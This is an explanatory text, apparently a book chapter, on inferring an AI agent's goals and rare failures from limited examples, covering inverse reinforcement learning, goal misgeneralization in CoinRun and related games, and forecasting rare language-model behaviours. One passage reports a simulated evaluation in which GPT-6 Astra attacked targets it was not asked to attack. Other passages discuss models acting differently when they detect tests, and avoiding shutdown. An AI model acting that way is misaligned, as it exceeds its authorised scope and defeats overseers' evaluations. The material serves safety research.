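One could fairly object that this is true but unimportant. A network that stopped at 10,000 different red lights could in principle drive through the next one because it is in an unfamiliar city, but hardly anyone would bet on it. Training doesn't pick policies at random, and step 4 doesn't imply that the two policies are equally plausible, only that the clips don't change their relative plausibility. Confidence that the network will stop must therefore come from assumptions about how this sort of agent generalizes. The reviewer can ask what supports those assumptions;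 for instance, someone may have tested similar agents in unfamiliar cities.

Occasionally the agent's design justifies generalizing from a clip to states not shown. The Ms. Pac-Man agents choose moves from seven features, so they make the same move whenever the feature values are the same, even in an unfamiliar maze. A clip therefore shows what they would do in many unseen positions, but not whether the move would be good, since a new maze might have a dead end that none of the features captures. The design of a neural network that takes the whole screen as input gives no such guarantee, so one has to assume something like "it does similar things in similar states" or "it pursues the same goal everywhere."

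### Rebuilding a policy from its summary

Lage and colleagues turned these two assumptions into programs and measured how well each could predict the agent's actions in the states that a summary leaves out. For the first assumption they used imitation learning. Their version links states by similarity and spreads the known actions along the links to states where the action is unknown. For the second they used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward, here a weighted sum of state features, that would explain the demonstrated behavior, and then plans toward that reward in the remaining states.

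Each program had its own way of choosing examples. For imitation, the algorithm added one state at a time, always the one that most reduced the number of wrong predictions in the states left out. For inverse reinforcement learning, another algorithm searched for a small set of trajectories that would exclude the same reward functions as the complete policy does. Several reward functions can remain even then, which leaves the agent's goal ambiguous among them. Lage and colleagues could then test each program on a summary made for the other.

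They used three test domains:

- a 9×9 grid of colored tiles, where each color carries a reward between −100 and 100;
- a 6×7 version of Pac-Man with one pellet, walls on three sides of it and one ghost that moves predictably;
- a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the state consists of six biomarkers and the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs.

The summaries held 24 states for the grid and the HIV simulator and 12 for Pac-Man. When each program worked from a summary made for it, imitation predicted more actions correctly in the HIV simulator and Pac-Man, while inverse reinforcement learning did better in the grid. In the grid, the imitation program lacked spatial information it needed, whereas the inverse reinforcement learning program could represent the policy perfectly.

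The choice of program mattered most when it didn't match the summary. For an experiment with human participants, Lage and colleagues picked one summary of each type for two of the domains, 12 states long for HIV and 24 for the grid. This is how often each program then predicted the right action in the states left out of the summary:

| Domain | Summary made for | Rebuilt by imitation | Rebuilt by inverse reinforcement learning |
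|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV simulator | inverse reinforcement learning | 76% | 91% |
| Grid | imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Grid | inverse reinforcement learning | 24% | 91% |

Random guessing is right 25% of the time in the HIV simulator and 20% in the grid. In the first row, both programs used the same twelve examples, but one predicted nine actions out of ten correctly and the other fewer than half. In the grid, the wrong pairing did about as badly as guessing.

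These summaries overstate the effect somewhat, because Lage and colleagues chose ones that showed the pattern clearly. Their averages over 75 repetitions per setting show the same pattern, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, inverse reinforcement learning did about equally well with either summary. In the HIV simulator, the imitation program mispredicted many actions from one summary made for inverse reinforcement learning, yet the policy it rebuilt earned nearly as much reward as the original. A reconstruction that predicts an agent's actions poorly may therefore still be good enough for someone who needs to know how well the agent will perform.

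The 91% is less encouraging for a reviewer than it looks. The "unseen" states were missing from the summary, but they came from the same grid or the same simulated patients, so these experiments didn't test off-distribution states. The selection algorithm for imitation also checked its predictions against the agent's real actions in those states, which is possible only if someone can run the agent there. In the grid, the agent's policy came from a planning algorithm that computes the best actions for the given rewards, so the assumption that the agent pursues a reward was true by construction. That assumption may not hold for a network trained by trial and error.

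A reviewer with some programming help could still use the mismatch by rebuilding the policy twice, once under each assumption, and listing the states where the two versions choose different actions. The examples don't settle what the agent does in those states, so those are the first states to ask about. Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence, since both could be wrong in the same way.

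### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as Claude or GPT reads instructions, chooses an action, carries it out with software tools, and reads the result. Its state is everything it has read so far in the task, so almost every state it encounters in use is new. Its output is also partly random, so the same request can get a harmless reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time.

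That randomness makes a better forecast possible than the 3/n rule, which only counts an episode as clean or not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each test query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's output shows a given bad behavior, even if no sampled output has shown it yet. Two sets of a thousand queries can both produce no failures, yet the highest elicitation probability might be one in a million in one set and one in a hundred in the other.

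The forecast depends on how p, the largest elicitation probability expected among a given number of queries, grows with that number. Jones and colleagues find that −ln p follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in queries divides it by roughly the same factor. If p were 0.1% for 100 queries and 1% for 1,000, −ln p would fall from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again would give the forecast for 10,000 queries.

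| Queries | −ln p | Largest elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

The real method fits a line through the ten highest scores in the test set, after a transformation that makes the relationship straight.

They tested the method on versions of Claude, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, and used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with up to 90,000. Across these settings, the forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

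They also gave the model 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They were off by 0.14 when no test prompt had pushed the probability of a bad answer above 50%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not predict what an agent does in open-ended work.

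Small risks add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

The forecast depends on the test queries and the queries in use coming from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues state as a formal assumption. They didn't study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries and that users may take models into new settings. They hope that past queries will be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, so that developers can build test sets from real usage. The forecast reaches much further than 3/n but, like the table of clean episodes, gives no information about states of a new kind.

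It can also fail without any shift, if a rare type of query doesn't lie on the line. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably triggers the bad behavior. A test set of 1,000 queries will lack the phrase 98% of the time, and its ten highest scores will then show no sign of it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extremes. A deliberate search for failures could find such a phrase, although they point out that searches miss things too.

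*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast with a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk. It splits 7,725 queries (309 questions in 25 wordings each) into a test set with 30% of them and a simulated deployment with the other 70%. It uses the test set to reliably predict the probability that at least one deployment query exceeds a given level of harm. The extrapolation is small, from about 2,300 queries to about 5,400, and both sets come from the same pool. Unless the split kept all the wordings of a question together, many of the deployment queries are rewordings of tested ones.

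Measured rates for agents that act on their own depend even more on the set-up. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. It reports how often GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, attacked targets it had not been asked to attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing reached a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, to measure what the model attempts without interventions.

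GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

The 29.2% rate refutes the claim that Astra never does this, but it comes from one configuration, so it doesn't estimate how often Astra does it at work. The classifiers were off, whereas OpenAI's standard safeguards include them. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. If a person had answered "no", the runs would have been different, and presumably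 the rate too.

No one can calculate a W between these runs and a company's daily use of the model, because that would require the probability of every possible working session in both settings. For GPT-5.5, the most we can conclude from the zero is that the rate is below 3/n for n runs of the same scenario, or below 3% if there were 100 runs.

Comparing models within one scenario is safer than applying a rate from that scenario to another, because both models faced the same conditions. But the ranking can also change with the tasks and with the kinds of misbehavior counted. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra looked better behaved than Sol. Monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, although Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

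AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, since the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs that the environment wasn't real. AISI also tested whether models undermine AI safety work, and it declined to conclude from good results that they never would. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

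Such awareness makes the problem of untested states severe. If a model can tell a test from real work, the signs of a test are part of its state, so no state from the test ever occurs in use. A policy that behaves well only when it sees those signs would produce the same clean test record as one that always behaves well. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, a model's reasoning about how someone grades, rewards or monitors it. But OpenAI currently measures this only where the model writes the reasoning in its chain of thought, its working notes, so the measurement would miss a model that recognized a test without writing so.

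## Listing the goals that fit the examples

Even if clips don't show a reviewer what an agent does in new states, she could predict some of that behavior if she could infer the agent's goal from them. If she knew that a car aims to reach its destination without hitting anyone, she could predict that it will brake for a pedestrian on a road where she has never seen it drive. But several goals usually fit the same clips, and some of them lead to different behavior elsewhere. She therefore needs a list of the goals that fit and the situations in which they lead to different behavior.

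### Inferring a reward from behavior

She can list the goals that fit the clips with inverse reinforcement learning, one of the two methods Lage and colleagues used to rebuild policies from summaries. In this field, a goal is a reward function, and it fits the clips if the observed actions are good under it.

A corridor has ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. A coin lies in cell 10, and an agent that can step left or right walks to it from wherever it starts. One candidate goal gives 1 point for reaching cell 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. From cell 8, a step right earns the point on the second step, so it is worth 0.9. A step left delays the point to the fourth step, so it is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Stepping right is also better in every other cell, so this goal fits the agent's behavior. A goal of 1 point for reaching cell 1 doesn't fit, because the agent steps right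 from cell 2, where a step left would earn the point at once.

In general, a reward function R fits a policy π if, in every state s and for every action a,

Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a)

Here Q_R is the future reward calculated from R, rather than the agent's own estimate. Each inequality removes some reward functions from the list, so a viewer can learn something about the agent's goal from the clips. But the clips only provide inequalities for the states they show.

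### Two sources of ambiguity

The list always contains more than one reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this.

Representational ambiguity arises because different numbers can express the same incentives. If four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent behaves identically in every environment under either set of rewards, so the reviewer doesn't need to know which set is the real one. Amin and Singh put constant rewards in the same category. If every state has the same reward, all policies are equally good, so a constant reward fits any clip and no further observation can rule it out. It is also useless for predicting behavior, and in practice people exclude it by assuming that the agent has some goal.

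Experimental ambiguity matters more to the reviewer. Here the candidate goals differ, but the agent never has to choose between them. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller one, and the agent goes through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x allows it. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In a third maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which gives some idea of the size of each reward.

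An experimenter who could rebuild the environment at will would need few such experiments, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state, and a similar search finds the least rewarding one. They then have the agent choose between staying in a given state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. They adjust the odds until the agent switches its choice, which places that state's reward between the two extremes.

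Inferring rewards from a single environment worked poorly in another test by Amin and Singh. They hid rewards in a 10×10 grid, with 10 points in one square, 1 point in each of five others and none elsewhere. They then tried many single mazes and several settings of a standard method for picking one reward function from the list. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points.

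A program that returns a single goal has used some rule to choose it from the goals that fit the examples. The standard method prefers rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead compares the demonstrators with a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, and picks the reward that separates them most. These rules may be sensible, but they are assumptions about goals and add no evidence from the clips. A reviewer who is told that "the agent's objective is X" should ask which rule produced X and which other goals fit the examples.

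### What unlimited observation leaves open

Adding more clips can still leave an agent's goal ambiguous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the ambiguity that remains even with infinitely many demonstrations.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A reward function can pay extra for every step toward the coin and charge for steps away from it, in amounts that cancel out over the whole route. Formally, the new reward for moving from s to s′ is

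R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number to each state. Summed over a long run, with discounting, every Φ cancels except that of the starting state. All routes from there gain or lose the same amount, and the best route stays the best. This is called potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

States that the agent never visits are a bigger problem. Skalse and colleagues show that if the observer sees only the trajectories of an optimal agent, the reward in unvisited states could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't give the agent a reason to enter them. For example, the car that always keeps to the right lane could have any preference about how to drive in the left lane, such as going at full speed, provided that changing lanes isn't worthwhile. If roadworks then force the car into the left lane, the goals on the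 list no longer predict the same behavior.

Even in familiar states, two goals that fit the same examples can value the same action differently if the environment responds differently. Suppose that hard braking on a simulated road stops the car before the line half the time and just past it the other half. One reward function gives 1 point in both cases. Another gives 100 points for stopping before the line and −98 for stopping past it. Both average 1 point, so the car's behavior in the simulator can't distinguish them. If the real road is icy and the car overshoots nine times out of ten, the first still averages 1 point, but the second averages −78.2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average value in the new one. They note that this result requires rewards that can depend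 on the state an action leads to.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that receive a bonus for randomness, like the highway policies trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and the probabilities reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another. Even so, its policy leaves the reward open. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function makes the observed policy optimal and makes v(s) the total the agent can expect from s:

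f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

In this formula, λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, T gives the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The ambiguity arises because the policy contains fewer independent numbers than the reward function. With ten states and two actions, the reward function consists of 20 numbers, but the policy has only ten independent ones because the two probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state. The policy alone therefore can't show whether an action is attractive for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to.

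A second environment can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward drives an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, its two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough. But the theorem requires the exact probability of every action in every state, which a few clips can't provide. It also requires the agent to act optimally for the same reward in both environments, and a network trained in only one of them may not.

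However, the reviewer doesn't need to identify the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the application at hand. She can leave ten goals on her list if all ten lead to the same actions wherever the agent will work.

### Go right or go to the coin

Suppose the designer of the corridor agent wanted it to collect the coin, which was always in cell 10 during training. "Go to the coin" is the intended goal. "Go right" is a proxy goal, a different aim that earns the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes trained agents that pursued the proxy goal when the two goals required different actions. The reviewer has only clips from training, and she wants to know which of the two goals the agent learned.

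Assume that an agent with either goal takes the action its goal recommends 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each observed step multiplies the odds between the goals by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(step | go to the coin) / P(step | go right)

In training, the agent is in one of cells 1 to 9 and the coin is in cell 10, so stepping right is the best action under both goals in all nine states. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 if the agent steps right and 0.05/0.05 = 1 if it slips and steps left. The reviewer's odds on the two goals should therefore be the same after a thousand clips as before the first.

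If the agent is in cell 6 and the coin is in cell 4, "go to the coin" recommends left and "go right" recommends right. A step left is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under "go to the coin", so it multiplies the odds in favor of that goal by 19. The goals still recommend different moves in cell 5, so a second step left multiplies the odds by 19 again, for a total factor of 361. A reviewer who started at even odds is now 99.7% confident that the agent goes to the coin. A reviewer who initially thought "go right" was 100 times as likely would end at 3.6 to 1 in favor of the coin. Two steps right would instead shift the odds toward "go right" by the same factor.

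A discriminating state for two candidate goals is one in which they call for different actions. The reviewer learned more about the agent's goal from two steps in such states than any number of clips from training could have shown.

A state that was not in training may still fail to distinguish between the goals. The agent and the coin can occupy different cells in 90 ways, of which training covers nine. In 45 of the 90, the coin is to the left of the agent and the goals lead to different actions. In the remaining 36, the coin has moved but is still to the agent's right. For example, a clip in which the agent starts in cell 3 and picks up a coin in cell 8 shows a new situation, but an agent that just goes right would pick up that coin too.

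Whether a state distinguishes between goals depends on which goals are being compared. A third possible goal is to go right if the coin is in cell 10 and left otherwise.

| Agent | Coin | Go right | Go to the coin | Left unless the coin is in cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | Cell 10 | right | right | right |
| Cell 6 | Cell 4 | right | left | left |
| Cell 6 | Cell 8 | right | right | left |

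The state with the coin in cell 4 can't distinguish the second goal from the third, but the state with the coin in cell 8 can, even though it couldn't distinguish the original pair. The third goal is contrived, and most people would consider it unlikely from the start. But the calculation only compares goals on the list, so it doesn't change the probability of a proxy goal that nobody thought of.

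The factor of 361 also depends on the agent's slips being independent. If a network always takes the same action in the same state, replaying it from cell 6 with the coin in cell 4 gives the reviewer no new information, so she learns more by varying the cells.

The same check works on a real summary. For each clip, the reviewer writes down what each goal on her list would have the agent do and looks for a clip where the answers differ. If five clips show a car stopping at red lights, always behind other stopped cars, then "stop at red lights" and "stop when the car in front stops" both fit. The two goals would have the car act differently at a red light with no car in front. The simulator probably produced that situation many times, in which case someone can search the recordings for it instead of building a new environment.

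### Choosing examples that reveal the objective

If the person making the summary knows the agent's objective, a program can automatically find examples that reveal it. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) developed a way to pick examples from which a viewer can infer a robot's objective. This is the best case for learning goals from examples, because the examples are chosen for that purpose.

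The robot is a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Its reward is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change of speed, turning, and distance from where it is supposed to go. The weights determine its driving style. If the lane it wants to enter is empty, a cautious car and an aggressive car merge in the same way, and the viewer learns nothing about the weights. If the other car is in that lane, the aggressive car may speed up and cut in, while the cautious car may slow down and merge behind.

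The method models the viewer as a Bayesian who starts with a range of possible weights and updates after every example. From 21,216 traffic situations, the program repeatedly picks the one in which the car's behavior would most increase the probability the viewer assigns to the correct weights. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would increase that probability.

A perfect reasoner could rule out every other set of weights from one example, because each would have produced at least a slightly different drive in the situation that the program chose. People can't see such small differences, so the program needs a more realistic model of the viewer. The version that worked best assumes that a viewer rejects a set of weights only if those weights would have led the car to take a visibly different path.

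In the main experiment, 161 people watched the chosen examples and then picked the car's path from four options in six new traffic situations. Their scores combined accuracy with confidence. Examples chosen using the best viewer model led to significantly higher scores than those chosen using the model of a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher than randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). The number of examples was almost unrelated to performance.

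People's performance depended on whether they had seen the car merge both in front of and behind another car. Those who had seen it merge only in front tended to think it always did so, and they did worse on the merge-behind test than people who had seen no merging at all. When the program also had to include an example of each strategy, viewers did better than with random examples, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

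Huang and colleagues show that good examples can help people predict a robot's behavior in situations they haven't seen. This depends on two assumptions, that the robot behaves optimally for its reward and that the reward belongs to a known set. The program and the viewer both start with the same five features, so only the weights are in question. Both assumptions are reasonable for a car whose engineers wrote the reward and whose planner computes the best path.

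For a trained network, the second assumption takes for granted much of what the reviewer wants to find out. The program picks examples that point to the correct weights, so someone has to supply those weights. The designer knows the reward used in training, but not whether the network has learned to pursue it or a proxy goal. And if the real goal is missing from the set of candidate goals, Bayes' rule spreads all the probability over the goals that are in it. A corridor viewer who considers only goals that involve getting the coin will conclude from the training clips that the agent wants the coin.

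### Goals and competence

The 95% in the corridor calculation was an assumption that the agent is competent, meaning that it usually does what serves its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can infer a goal from behavior without some assumption of this kind.

They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. When the corridor agent walks to the coin, for example, at least three explanations fit:

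- The agent wants the coin and always chooses the best action.
- The agent wants to avoid the coin and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- The agent has no goal and follows a fixed rule that happens to lead to the coin.

Moving the coin doesn't distinguish the first two explanations, because they predict the same step in every state of every environment. Experiments that remove the experimental kind of ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe therefore don't remove this one.

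Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Reversing both the goal and the planner makes this program only slightly longer, so the original and reversed explanations are about equally simple. The third explanation is among the simplest of all, because it contains little beyond the policy itself, which every explanation has to reproduce. They conjecture from qualitative arguments that a reasonable account of a person's values and biases is more complicated than these degenerate explanations, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a notion that has no agreed definition.

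Judging goals may still be possible. People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann propose finding a minimal set of these assumptions and learning the rest from data.

Their argument is about human preferences, and part of it matters little to someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do. The agent that wants the coin takes the same steps everywhere as its mirror image, so either description gives the right prediction. Milder failures of competence matter more in practice. Suppose the corridor agent, in cell 6 with the coin in cell 4, walks right. It may have learned to go right, or it may want the coin but detect only coins to its right, and walk right whenever it sees none. The two agents behave identically in this corridor, but a better sensor would fix only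 the second.

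## Checking against agents that learned the wrong goal

The corridor agent was invented, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues have moved the coin on trained agents. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained neural networks in video games where a proxy goal earned the same reward as the intended goal, then altered the games so that the two goals required different actions. These agents are a good check on policy summaries because researchers know how they behave outside training. For each agent, a reviewer can work out what a summary would have shown her and whether it would have given her reason to suspect a wrong goal.

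### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent that fails in a new environment may have lost its skill and, for example, get stuck in a corner or move at random. Researchers call this capability misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, the agent still acts competently in the new environment but scores poorly because it seems to pursue a reward other than the intended one.

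This definition needs a way to tell competent behavior from aimless behavior. They use an existing method that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R)

P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · η(d)

In the first sum, R runs over possible goals, and P(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce this trajectory. In the second, d runs over fixed rules that turn an observation into an action without any goal. The prior η is the probability of each goal or rule before seeing the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and P_agent is on average higher than P_device for the trajectories it produces there.

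To validate the test, they constructed four kinds of trajectories on a 20×20 grid, without training any agent. Every accessible square was a possible goal, and the goalless rules reacted only to the type of cell directly ahead. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Constructed trajectory | −log P_agent | −log P_device | Probability that it is goal-directed |
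|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start, unless they meet a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

As intended, the test classifies the random steps as aimless and the walk to the old place as goal-directed. But the same policy, "go to the old place", produced the trajectories in the first two rows, and the first row gets the same 0.9999 as the robust policy in the last row. Only the low reward shows that the goal is wrong, and nobody can measure that reward before running the agent somewhere new.

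Langosco and colleagues admit that the test is hard to apply to real agents because it needs a sensible prior over goals and the calculation soon becomes too large. For their trained networks, they instead proposed a likely proxy goal and checked whether the networks' behavior matched it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new environment. They count it as capable if it could learn to do so with a little extra training or a better prompt. The corridor agent that detects only coins to its right is a borderline case. If brief training would teach it to find the others, its failure can count as goal misgeneralization; otherwise, it lacks a capability. This definition of capability, which they call provisional, doesn't require the model to contain any representation of a goal.

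Capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is biased, the improved policy plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

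CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with the screen's pixels as input. The levels differed in layout, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

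After training, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This behavior was consistent across several training runs with different random starting points.

A summary of this agent would have looked excellent. In every training level, the route to the coin is also the route to the end, so any clip from these levels shows the agent dodging enemies and then collecting the coin. Choosing clips at random, showing 50 games instead of five, or favoring diverse clips would not help, because the agent would act the same way in every recorded state whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. A count of failures would look just as good, since it would cover only levels with the coin at the end.

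The viewer would still have learned from clips chosen to show extreme situations that the agent can get past enemies in layouts it has never encountered, a skill it kept after the change. But she would be wrong to infer from that skill that the agent is trying to reach the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made the agents miss it much less often in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

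### Value estimates that don't respond to the coin

These agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward from the current state. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, so they might reflect the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin, the game's only source of reward, made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image affected the estimate most, and the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

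They then made the end wall permeable. If the agent had been trying to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back to it, since the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. But it ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. If these cases are a fair sample, the agent would stop at such a wall less than 3% of the time. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

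This is a problem for summaries that choose states by importance, though this is an inference, since Langosco and colleagues didn't compute importance scores. HIGHLIGHTS needs a Q-value for each action, but their agent's critic gives only one value per state. Someone could work around this by simulating each action and using the critic's estimate for the resulting state. The gap between the best and worst actions would probably be large near the end wall, where the estimates are highest, and wherever a wrong move is fatal. The summary would then favor clips of the agent reaching the wall, which in training levels look like clips of it collecting the coin.

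The same scores could hide the problem even in recordings from levels where the coin had moved. When the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the critic's estimate barely depends on whether the coin is there, so the moment gets a low score and the summary probably shows another clip instead. The moment would stand out only if the program added the game's reward for each simulated step to the critic's estimates, because touching the coin would then add 10 points.

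### Corners, colors and keys

Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of proxy goals in three maze games. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner.

They also trained mice with the cheese in varying places within a region around that corner. Going to the corner then no longer always led to the cheese, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A reviewer who sees the cheese in a slightly different place in each clip might conclude that the mouse follows the cheese, but the cheese's position may have varied too little in training for the mouse to learn to do so.

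In the second maze, the agent's training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location was no longer a clue. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the color and the shape of its old target. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The agent did well if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things, but learned the wrong goal if it was supposed to collect lines. A reviewer with clips of yellow lines would need to ask the designer which was intended before she knew what to check for.

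In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

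In the key game, unlike the other two, the proxy never matched the intended goal perfectly. But the agent's behavior in training was a good strategy for opening chests, so a viewer would have had no reason to criticize it. She might have noticed the problem by asking what the agent does when it already has enough keys, which would have been rare in training, when keys were scarce.

These results can help a reviewer set her prior odds between goals that fit the clips equally well. When an object was always in one place, these networks tended to learn the place as the goal, and when color and shape coincided, they mostly learned the color. But the results come from one training algorithm and one type of network, so she shouldn't rely on these preferences in a very different system.

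### The objection that the games were built to fail

A skeptic could reply that Langosco and colleagues deliberately put the coin in the same place in every level, and that a sensible engineer would have moved it around. The experiments might therefore show only how to produce a bad agent.

The CoinRun agent is proof that an agent can master 100,000 varied levels, and its clips can all look right, without it having learned the intended goal. Its training levels varied widely, but not in the one feature that separated the intended goal from the one it learned.

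Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to prefer a proxy when it is simpler to learn or is rewarded more often during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

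But both conditions together don't guarantee the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show it, so the experiments can't establish how often it happens. They would like someone to vary the features that stay fixed during training, one at a time, and measure what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization.

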